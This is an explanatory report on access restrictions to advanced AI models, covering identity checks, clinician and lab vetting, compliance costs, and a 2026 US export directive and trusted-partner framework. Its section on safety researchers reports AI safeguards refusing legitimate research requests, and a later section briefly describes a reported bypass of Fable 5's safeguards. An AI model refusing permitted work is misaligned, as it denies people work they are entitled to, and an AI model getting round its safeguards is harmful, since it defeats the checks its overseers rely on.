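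Old addresses are much more common, particularly among young people who move often. Whether they matter depends on which details the checking company compares, and OpenAI's support staff won't explain the checks behind a refusal. Fatima and colleagues suggest that identity checks would work better if companies could consult official sources such as state driving records, which might confirm the details on a badly photographed licence.

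### The security key and the shared phone

Besides the physical security key, individuals applying to OpenAI's Daybreak need a second secure way to sign in, such as another key or a passkey stored on a phone. Anyone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. OpenAI can also withdraw approval if a member no longer has a qualifying key, and the member must then repeat the identity check and reapply, with no guarantee of success.

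A person who shares a phone with relatives can probably use it to take a selfie for an identity check, but may not be able to keep a passkey on it. OpenAI also considers device health, so an applicant who borrows a phone might be penalized if its owner hasn't updated it.

### People who choose not to apply

Some people could pass the check but don't want to give a private company a scan of their face or a copy of their immigration papers. They may fear a data breach, since they can't change their face as they would a stolen password. They may also worry that the record will reach the authorities. An immigrant with a valid passport but an expired visa might decide that access to a better model isn't worth the risk.

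The GSA study can't show how many people fear online identity checks, because its participants all volunteered and signed consent forms, and people with strong fears probably never joined. The checking companies also had to delete participants' data within 24 hours. Methods that prove one fact about a person without revealing the whole document could reassure some people with these fears.

### What happened to some OpenAI applicants

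In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user who claimed to be a security researcher at a large company described failing verification even though Persona, the company OpenAI uses for identity checks, had accepted their documents. OpenAI's page showed a message that it couldn't verify the user's identity or that the account was ineligible. The user tried four or five times without success, although Anthropic had approved them instantly for its own programme.

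The user suspected that an accidental application for an organisation had caused the problem. A colleague on the same team reportedly passed the check after trying several devices. OpenAI's staff replied that the programme did not allow retries or appeals at the time, although the page told the user to try again.

These two people's experiences, described by one of them, can't show how often the process fails. People who pass at the first attempt have little reason to write about it. But the case shows that a legitimate applicant can pass the identity check and still not get access, so Persona's success rate alone would not show how many people OpenAI approves.

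OpenAI has acknowledged one wider failure, a technical fault that led it to remove access from some Daybreak Blue accounts. It wrote "This was our error" in its notice, but didn't say how many accounts lost access or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the check.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a programme has five steps: an accepted document, a readable photograph of it, a live selfie, a face match and a database check. At each step, 97% of legitimate applicants in group A pass, compared with 92% in group B. If failing one step doesn't make a person more likely to fail another, about 86% of group A (0.97⁵) and 66% of group B (0.92⁵) pass all five. The gap of five percentage points at each step becomes about 20 points overall.

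Failures are unlikely to be independent, because a bad camera can spoil both the document photograph and the selfie. The overall pass rates would remain 97% and 92% if the same people failed every step, but if nobody failed more than one step, each overall failure rate would be the sum of the failure rates at each step.

| Hypothetical pattern of failures | Group A passes | Group B passes | Gap |
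|---|---|---|---|
| The same people fail every step | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| Failures are independent | 86% | 66% | 20 points |
| Nobody fails more than one step | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Failures are independent, and half of those who fail a step pass it on a second try | 93% | 82% | 11 points |

The GSA rejection rates already combine several of these steps, so multiplying them by the DHS error rates would count some failures twice.

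In the last row, a second attempt reduces the gap from 20 points to 11 because group B has more failures to correct. This assumes that second attempts work equally well for both groups. A person can retake a blurred photograph, but someone who failed because of facial paralysis will probably fail again.

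## Who lacks the licence, employer or track record that vetting asks for?

Many AI programmes check what applicants do as well as who they are. As proof, they may accept a professional licence, an institution that vouches for the applicant, or a public record of past work. Medical librarians, independent biologists and new security testers can all do legitimate work without having the kind of proof a programme accepts. Some of these people have described being shut out, while for others the only evidence of exclusion is the wording of the rules.

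### AI tools for licensed clinicians

About 650,000 US doctors, roughly two-thirds of the total, use OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions from medical research. That figure comes from the company, as reported in Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). To sign up, doctors need a National Provider Identifier, a number the US government issues to healthcare providers. The service is free because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it.

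The NPI rule keeps out people whose job is to judge medical sources. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian, who summed up her position as "No NPI, no access." She couldn't assess how well the chatbot searched or help doctors find the full text of the studies it cited. The librarian who wrote the wiki page couldn't get in either. A hospital library can't solve the problem by buying a subscription, because OpenEvidence has no institutional licence, according to Mayo Clinic's *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?*

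Other people without a clinical licence do get access. WHSLA's *Open Evidence-Krafty Librarian* (2025), a post on a health librarians' blog, describes how its writer entered the hospital's NPI and got an account without trouble. The Miami Herald describes two medical students consulting OpenEvidence at a hospital. When a service checks only a number, it may mainly exclude people who take the rule literally.

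OpenAI's stricter version, described in *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, is a free service that requires both an NPI and a licence that an outside company can verify. It is open to physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. Registered nurses, dentists and psychologists are not listed, although states license them too. Doximity, a network for doctors, also offers its AI tool free to verified US clinicians.

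These rules extend any unfairness in licensing to AI access. If an exam wrongly keeps someone from becoming a pharmacist, that person loses both the occupation and the tool. A doctor who trained abroad and works as a medical assistant while preparing for American exams may understand the chatbot's answers well but has no US licence. Even a valid foreign licence may not help. *OpenEvidence outside the US*, published by the competitor iatroX, reports that OpenEvidence's terms exclude users in the UK and the EU whatever their credentials.

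Excluded users can still ask a general chatbot medical questions, so it is unclear how much they lose. Two studies quoted on the UBC page had opposite results. In one, general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat OpenEvidence on 500 exam questions, 500 items from a health benchmark and 100 real queries from doctors. In the other, 149 physicians compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and they preferred its answers to those of three general models. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 to 39 percentage points.

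The studies may disagree partly because their real questions were first put to different tools. In one study, general models did better on 100 queries that doctors had originally put to a general model, and in the other, OpenEvidence did better on queries that doctors had originally put to OpenEvidence. People may learn to ask each tool the kind of question it handles well.

Better answers also don't guarantee healthier patients. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* describes research on a different AI system for clinicians. One study found fewer documented errors, but a later trial of a newer version found no significant change in how often treatment failed within 14 days.

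Unlike the cybersecurity and biology programmes, the clinician tools restrict access for reasons that have little to do with stopping attackers. OpenEvidence says in its 2025 terms that its services are for health professionals, and warns consumers not to treat the information as medical advice. This is the paternalistic case for licensing that Friedman described, and it applies more to a worried patient than to a librarian. Advertising may be another reason for the restriction, since drug companies presumably pay more to reach people who can prescribe.

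### When an institution has to apply

In biology, the most restricted models are open to organisations, not individuals. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life sciences research, to vetted US companies such as Amgen and Moderna (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*). In June, OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

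OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now lists two ways to get access. An organisation can apply under a business agreement with OpenAI, or the head of a laboratory at a US university can apply for the group. One laboratory's approval doesn't cover the rest of the university. A doctoral student whose supervisor doesn't apply therefore cannot apply alone, however suitable the project.

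Start-ups with the right agreement can apply to use GPT-Rosalind, but only for internal work, so a young company that wants to sell software to biologists can't build its product on the model.

Community laboratories, where amateurs and small projects share equipment, face a different problem. OpenAI lists "separation of duties for privileged roles" among the insider-risk controls for its broader biology programme, meaning that no one person controls every sensitive step. A biologist who works alone can't separate duties. A community laboratory with a committee and a teaching programme might do better, because OpenAI's approved uses include supervised scientific education.

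In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), Digital Rights Foundation asks who decides which users of such models are "legitimate" and worries about researchers outside Western institutions. The paper gives no count of those whom developers have refused access.

Some institutional requirements affect only the price of access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, companies can't get the free seats offered to academic and non-profit research groups, but they can buy the same abilities at the standard price. At $20 a month for each seat, a five-person start-up would pay $1,200 a year for what a university group of the same size gets free.

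Independent researchers can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project from another Anthropic scheme, AI for Science. Anthropic said in August that any researcher could apply, and the official rules accept individuals aged 18 or over. Applicants with an employer or university must get its consent where required, a step that unaffiliated applicants don't face. But a help page still says the credits are for researchers in academia and non-profit organisations, which could put off independent scientists who read it first. The credits also don't give access to the biology uses that Anthropic blocks.

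### Winning access and being allowed to use it

Belonging to a university doesn't guarantee access either. In September 2026, Lavinda examined 15 ways for academic and non-profit researchers to get AI models or computing power. Ten met the study's conditions, which were to offer advanced models or computing explicitly meant for AI, name academic or non-profit researchers as users, publish terms openly, and be taking applications or planning to do so again. AI companies ran six of these programmes, a US public agency one, and universities or a consortium three. Lavinda left out two general cloud-credit schemes whose pages didn't mention AI and three programmes that had closed to applicants.

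Lavinda saved each programme's terms on 19 September and recorded ten features, such as who could apply, how long access lasted and who was liable for misuse. Lavinda tested the coding rules on three programmes, revised them once and then finalised them. All ten programmes were then coded in two AI-assisted passes, each without access to the other's answers.

| Of the ten programmes, how many... | First pass | Second pass |
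|---|---|---|
| state at least one condition for applicants | 9 | 9 |
| admit only certain types of institution | 5 | 5 |
| don't say how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| report no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| don't say who is liable | 5 | 7 |
| show no clear path from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 | 9 |

Each pass found only three hidden requirements across the ten programmes, far fewer than Lavinda had expected. The programmes were usually clear about who could apply but much vaguer about what happened after an award. Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the distance between winning access and having permission to use it for the intended research.

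The figures in the last row are the least reliable. The two passes agreed on only five programmes, and their kappa score was 0.275, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The row also counts programmes whose terms were unclear, so it doesn't show that researchers in eight or nine of the programmes hit a barrier.

Lavinda also followed one award as head of the research group that received it. The group, at a US university, had won 25 places on an AI plan for scientists. University policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the plan with scientific literature and public data, and what approval they would need. The system automatically created a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had given a decision, asked for documents or suggested another route. The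 university had not replied when Lavinda published the paper.

One case can't show how common such delays are, and the university never refused. But a slow university could cause its researchers to lose their free places, because Anthropic's offer to scientists lasts 12 months and the company may move a group to standard pricing if it is inactive for 90 days.

Other universities make it easier. The University of Rhode Island's IT service advertised Anthropic's offer to researchers and told them where to apply. Two groups that win the same award may get very different access, depending on whether anyone at their university is responsible for approving it.

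### Safety researchers without a programme

Some AI safety researchers outside the major developers have run into blocks that no published programme seems designed to lift. In 2026, several reported that safeguards on recent Claude models had interrupted their work, including research on controlling AI systems and experiments with small models. One got a refusal after asking for help with code for an unusual model design, and another after removing the most technical sentence from the request. A different researcher used about two million tokens on similar work without a block, so the filters may have reacted to particular words or to something earlier in the conversation.

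Researchers whose work triggers the cybersecurity filters can try the cybersecurity programmes, but those don't obviously help someone blocked while studying how models learn. An established organisation may be able to make its own arrangement. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI gave METR, a group that tests advanced models, a version without the usual safeguards. An independent researcher has less bargaining power and no formal way to apply. These complaints about blocked research predate Fable 5.2, which blocks fewer requests, so the problem may now be smaller.

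### The newcomer's problem

A public record of past work lets applicants without a famous employer show what they can do, but they may need the restricted tool to build that record. A testing firm can support its application to Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recent credit for finding a software flaw, but firms that already have access can look for the same flaws with a stronger model and report them first.

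Suppose a widely used program has 100 undiscovered flaws. A newcomer with ordinary tools could find 20 of them in a year, but approved teams find and report 90 of the 100 first. If those teams are as likely to find the newcomer's 20 as any others, only about two are left for the newcomer. The real number could be lower, because the flaws that are easiest for the newcomer to find are probably easy for everyone.

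Newcomers have ways out of this circle. Programmers write new code with new flaws every day. Testers earned credits long before these models existed, and an individual can now build a record with the help of Anthropic's Defense Access. The newcomer's problem therefore looks more like a delay than a permanent ban, though the length of the delay is unknown.

Scientific programmes can create the same problem. When Anthropic launched AI for Science in 2025, it planned to choose researchers partly by their "contributions to science", according to BusinessGhana's *Anthropic launches a program to support scientific research*. A doctoral student with a good idea but no publications would have struggled to compete with a professor. The rules of August 2026 provide for an evaluation of the application and a biosecurity assessment, and don't list past contributions as a criterion. That seems better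 for newcomers, although reviewers may still favour applicants with many papers.

A public record can also understate a person's experience. Someone who has spent ten years testing a bank's systems may be unable to publish any of that work. Anthropic accepts redacted reports from in-house teams, but a tester who leaves to work alone probably can't take those reports with them.

### Why small organisations pay more per person

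Even when a small organisation could meet every requirement, applying may not be worth the cost. Suppose compliance work, such as legal advice, security changes and staff time spent on forms, costs every applicant $6,000. A team of 75 pays $80 per person, while someone working alone pays the full $6,000.

More generally, a fixed cost F shared by n users comes to F/n each. If access is worth v dollars to each user, applying makes financial sense only when v is at least F/n. The table assumes that v is $500.

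| Hypothetical team | Cost per person | Gain or loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | $6,000 | −$5,500 |
| 5 people | $1,200 | −$700 |
| 12 people | $500 | $0 |
| 75 people | $80 | +$420 |

Teams with fewer than 12 members would stay away, even if the developer would have approved every one of them.

Some compliance costs grow with the team, since 75 people need more devices and background checks than one. If compliance costs $3,000 plus $40 a person, the team of 75 still pays $6,000, or $80 a person. The person working alone now pays $3,040, roughly half as much as before but still 38 times the large team's cost per person.

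Whether applicants can justify spending money to get access depends on what they would earn from it, as well as on their size. A consultant who could earn an extra $10,000 with the model should be willing to spend $6,000 to get it. A volunteer who maintains free software earns nothing from finding a flaw, even if the repair protects millions of people. Legal risk can also be harder for small applicants to bear. Under OpenAI's biology terms, a third-party claim that a large drug company could absorb might bankrupt a start-up.

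### Which exclusions are documented?

| Group | Evidence of exclusion | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|
| Medical librarians | Documented: two librarians couldn't get OpenEvidence accounts | Another librarian got in with a hospital's NPI |
| Registered nurses, dentists and psychologists | Follows directly from OpenAI's list of eligible clinicians | General version of ChatGPT |
| University researchers awaiting permission | Documented in one case, as a delay | A university with a clear approval process |
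| Students | Inferred for GPT-Rosalind; some medical students do use OpenEvidence | A supervisor who applies for the group |
| Independent biologists and community laboratories | Inferred from rules written for organisations | General models, with some biology blocked |
| Start-ups | Stated for free science seats and for products built on GPT-Rosalind; inferred for compliance costs | Paid plans and internal use |
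| AI safety researchers | Documented by their own reports of blocked requests | A private arrangement with a developer |
| New security testers | Inferred from the value placed on past work | Defense Access or professional certificates |

Who gets access may differ from what the published rules suggest. Developers can make exceptions, as OpenAI does for a few individuals with Daybreak Red access, and they can refuse applicants who meet every published requirement.

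The documented cases also overrepresent groups that often write about their work online, such as librarians and AI safety researchers, because their complaints are easy to find. A biologist at a community laboratory who reads the application form and gives up probably won't tell anyone.

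## What happens when nationality or government approval decides access?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two newest models, and the company ended up shutting out Americans too. A professional licence or a record of finding software flaws made no difference. The government withdrew the order within three weeks, but it has since helped decide which organisations get the most powerful models first. By mid-October it had not published its rules for those decisions.

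### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

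Formally, the letter imposed a licence requirement, so Anthropic needed the department's permission before any "foreign person" could use either model. The export rules apply that term to people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents and, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, to organisations incorporated abroad. A French engineer with a green card could in principle have kept using Fable, but a French student on a visa could not.

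Anthropic had no quick way to check users' citizenship, because an email address or a bank card doesn't show it. It disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models running.

Some users who lost access had no plausible link to the threat. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two systems when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a Californian legal software company, relied on Canadian developers working from Canada, who would have been cut off even by a perfect nationality check.

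A lasting nationality rule would require developers to check citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls. A US citizen with a driver's licence but no passport could pass an ordinary identity check but fail a citizenship check, because a licence usually doesn't prove citizenship.

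On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 only. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to listed entities, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees, according to the terms quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and institutions were to regain access.

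The second letter made a person's employer matter more than their nationality:

| Who wants to use Mythos 5? | 12 June order as written | What happened after 12 June | After the 26 June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen at a listed organisation | No licence needed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Indian citizen on a work visa at a listed organisation | Licence needed | Blocked | Allowed |
| US citizen working alone | No licence needed | Blocked | Still blocked |
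| Organisation based abroad | Licence needed | Blocked | Still blocked |

OpenAI announced a similar restriction the same day. At the administration's request, it limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 government-approved customers, which it did not name. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI called the limit temporary and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

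The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy officials. Mythos 5 remained limited to US organisations at first. Anthropic said it would work with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

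### The executive order and the unpublished framework

The government's role in choosing early users comes from a separate document, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs officials to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

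Developers can volunteer such a model for government review for up to 30 days before they give it to anyone else. They can also work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who get it before the public. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or set out how an organisation can become one.

Other parts of the order could widen access. Officials must help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. They rarely have the staff to complete a demanding application, so help from a government agency could matter more to them than looser rules. But the order doesn't guarantee any of them access.

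The order also created a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War as the departments implementing it.

On 4 August, White House staff presented the framework for reviewing models to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it. Companies that weren't invited didn't learn which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Under the few terms reported in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), developers would keep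 the models in high-security environments and log who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would share the review.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls trusted partner membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign governments could qualify.

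These questions were still open on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The framework had not yet been published, and Conner asked whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

### Is participation voluntary?

A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for the lists of partners in Glasswing and Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* presents this change as having already happened, while Quartz (2026), working from the same CNBC report, describes the administration as "moving to take control".

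One of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle would approve the companies. That would go well beyond the task the executive order gives the clearinghouse, which is to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. The claim rests on anonymous sources, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own statement, at the release of GPT-5.6, that the government had asked it to limit access.

The official's statement may be literally accurate, because the order's section on model releases says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. But that limit applies only to the order, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic ten days later under export law. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, was asked at a congressional hearing in July whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. He said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools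 at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

A developer can decline to submit its partner list, but doing so is risky. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only and warns that a president could use it to punish opponents. The published evidence doesn't show that the government has removed a company from a list for political reasons, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it had without seeing the list or the criteria.

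### The security case and its critics

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public defence of the order, which came from David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused.

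Officials may also have reason to suspend access before the facts are settled. If a bypass gave foreign attackers the abilities of Mythos, each day of argument could mean more break-ins, whereas officials could reverse a mistaken suspension. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes this argument and finds the government's case persuasive.

Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that are impossible to bypass, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all releases.

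Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters he had found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he may have had a commercial interest in keeping such models available, but other security leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

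Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. The end of the ban doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody has explained what changed before 30 June. Anthropic may have fixed a serious weakness, or officials may have concluded that the weakness was small.

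Even if the danger was real, nationality was a crude way to sort users. Suppose that 1,000 American and 1,000 foreign defenders want to use a model, along with two American criminals and eight attackers who work for foreign governments. A rule that admits only Americans rejects every foreign defender and admits both criminals. It stops all eight foreign attackers only if they apply under their real identities. If half of them use an American's account, the rule stops four attackers and wrongly rejects 1,000 defenders. The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case lied about who they worked for, so some would presumably lie about their nationality too.

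Barred attackers may also find another model to use. The week Gold Eagle launched, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had defended the June order, now warned that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only on goods that pass through physical chokepoints, such as ports where officials can check serial numbers. That objection is less convincing for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did.

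The order could also have slowed the repair of the safeguards, which it was meant to force. Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign staff from the models might have excluded some of the researchers best able to do that work.

### How a whole continent can end up outside

Access rules can exclude countries without mentioning nationality. In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, a paper for a June conference in Addis Ababa, Gorsky (2026) argues that this has happened to Africa. Gorsky lists the known members of the Mythos programme, which include Apple, Microsoft, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and finds no African government, operator or university among them.

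Gorsky describes two "locks". The first is that developers decide who gets the strongest models, and no decision by an African government can change that. The second is Africa's dependence on Chinese equipment. Huawei built an estimated 70% of the continent's 4G networks, and the Western countries whose firms have the restricted models also restrict Huawei. Gorsky concludes that the networks most in need of the new defensive tools run on equipment from suppliers who can't get those tools.

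The claim about membership is plausible but hard to verify, because Gorsky names only 11 of the roughly 200 partners Anthropic had by early June. An African bank or telephone company could have been among the others. The paper also dates the programme to autumn 2025, although Anthropic announced it in April 2026, so it isn't a reliable guide to the details.

Anthropic's original selection rule put organisations with the most widely used software first. This could have excluded Africans unintentionally, because the firms whose software runs on most of the world's computers are largely American. But it could also have favoured some African organisations. Gorsky puts the value of transactions on Africa's mobile-money systems at about $1.4 trillion a year, and a successful attack on one of the largest could hurt many people.

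Wider access would solve only part of the problem, because people still have to check and repair the flaws a model finds. In 2023, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals and South Africa 57,269, compared with 482,985 in the United States. Africa also has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, though that matters less for a model that users reach over the internet.

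Gorsky also relies on Anthropic's forecast that other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards. African defenders would spend those months without the restricted model, after which attackers would have an unrestricted one. Gorsky therefore recommends partnerships with developers and agreements to share threat intelligence, since training thousands of specialists would take too long.

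Access has widened since the paper appeared. An independent tester in Nairobi may well meet the requirements for Anthropic's Defense Access, and GPT-Rosalind is no longer limited to US organisations. But rules based on country persisted, including OpenAI's regional limits on Daybreak and Anthropic's initial US-only release of Mythos 5.1 for biology. Gorsky's description of access in June therefore shouldn't be applied to all of 2026, but neither developer has published the number of approved users by country, which would show how much has changed.

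### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

A RUSI commentary describes the June directive and the executive order as parts of one trend, in which governments treat access to AI as a national security matter and a small circle of officials and companies decides who gets it.

Access tiers are fragmented because each developer writes its own and the government adds another, so "trusted partner" can mean something different in every scheme. RUSI notes that the phrase doesn't describe a level of access. A researcher can't tell from it whether the safeguards will be off, for example, or how long access will last.

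People outside the United States can also be excluded. Allied users learned in June that they could lose a model overnight, which gives their governments a reason to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Glasswing had foreign members, so RUSI goes too far when it describes all countries other than the US as left outside. But those members depended on American decisions to keep their access.

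RUSI calls the third consequence capture, meaning that the government can shape what a company sells by bargaining with it alone. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. RUSI argues that a published standard for the whole industry would give developers something to cite when they resist.

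RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let the AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers can read in advance what the office may ask for, whereas the American threshold is classified.

The comparison is limited because the two European articles govern a regulator's access to a model, not customers' access. They show that a government can examine powerful models under published rules, but not that a published list of criteria for trusted partners would exclude fewer people.

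### What can a refused person or firm do?

A refused applicant's options depend on who made the decision. When a developer refuses on its own initiative, the applicant can usually apply again or go to a competitor. If it refused because of the applicant's citizenship, US civil rights law may also help.

Section 1981, a federal law dating from 1866, gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it stops private companies from discriminating against non-citizens. The Fifth Circuit held in *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* in the 1980s that it doesn't. Congress later amended the law to state that it covers private discrimination, and the Second Circuit held in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) that it bars private discrimination against non-citizens.

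California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, goes further. Its Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status, though they may discriminate by immigration status where federal law requires it. A developer that chose to admit only US citizens would therefore run a greater legal risk than one obeying an export order. These laws would do little for a researcher in Lagos, who is outside both jurisdictions. They also don't clearly forbid restricting access to US organisations, because that restriction depends on where an organisation is based rather than on its employees' citizenship.

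Challenging the government is harder because the export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of agencies. A challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Legion argues, among other things, that the directive exceeds the government's legal powers.

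Legion's argument depends on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user never receives the model, which stays on a server and sends back text. The export bureau told companies in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

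The government could argue that access may gradually transfer some of the technology, because a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This argument is doubtful, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might also count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. He considers the legal basis plausible but thinks a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

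The order's breadth is another weakness. One of the rules the Commerce Department cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied equally to Canadians. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had regularly sent private letters like this one before, but to restrict semiconductor sales to particular parties.

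The government restored Fable 5 a week after Legion filed its complaint, which made the case much less urgent. A ruling could still determine whether officials may use the same method again. But courts often defer to the government on security. In Anthropic's separate case against the Pentagon, a divided appeals court accepted the national security grounds for excluding Claude from the military's supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

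A firm missing from the trusted partner list has less basis for a challenge than Legion, which could point to an order that cut off its service. The June executive order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. The firm can't prove it met the criteria because none have been published, and if the White House maintains that it doesn't approve releases, there may be no official refusal to challenge. The firm may never find out whether the developer or the government left it off.

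At Kessler's hearing, members of both parties objected to this way of governing. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

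## When does restricted access concentrate capability?

Restricted access concentrates capability when approved users keep pulling further ahead of everyone else. This happens only if outsiders lack a close substitute for the restricted tool, wait a long time to get it, and gain little from what insiders do with it. The insiders' gains must also build on one another. Restrictions on older research tools sometimes held newcomers back for years. But people who have lost access to an AI model have mostly switched to another one, and the better studies have measured small losses or none.

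Much of this evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes access for some people but not for others.

### Mice and satellite images

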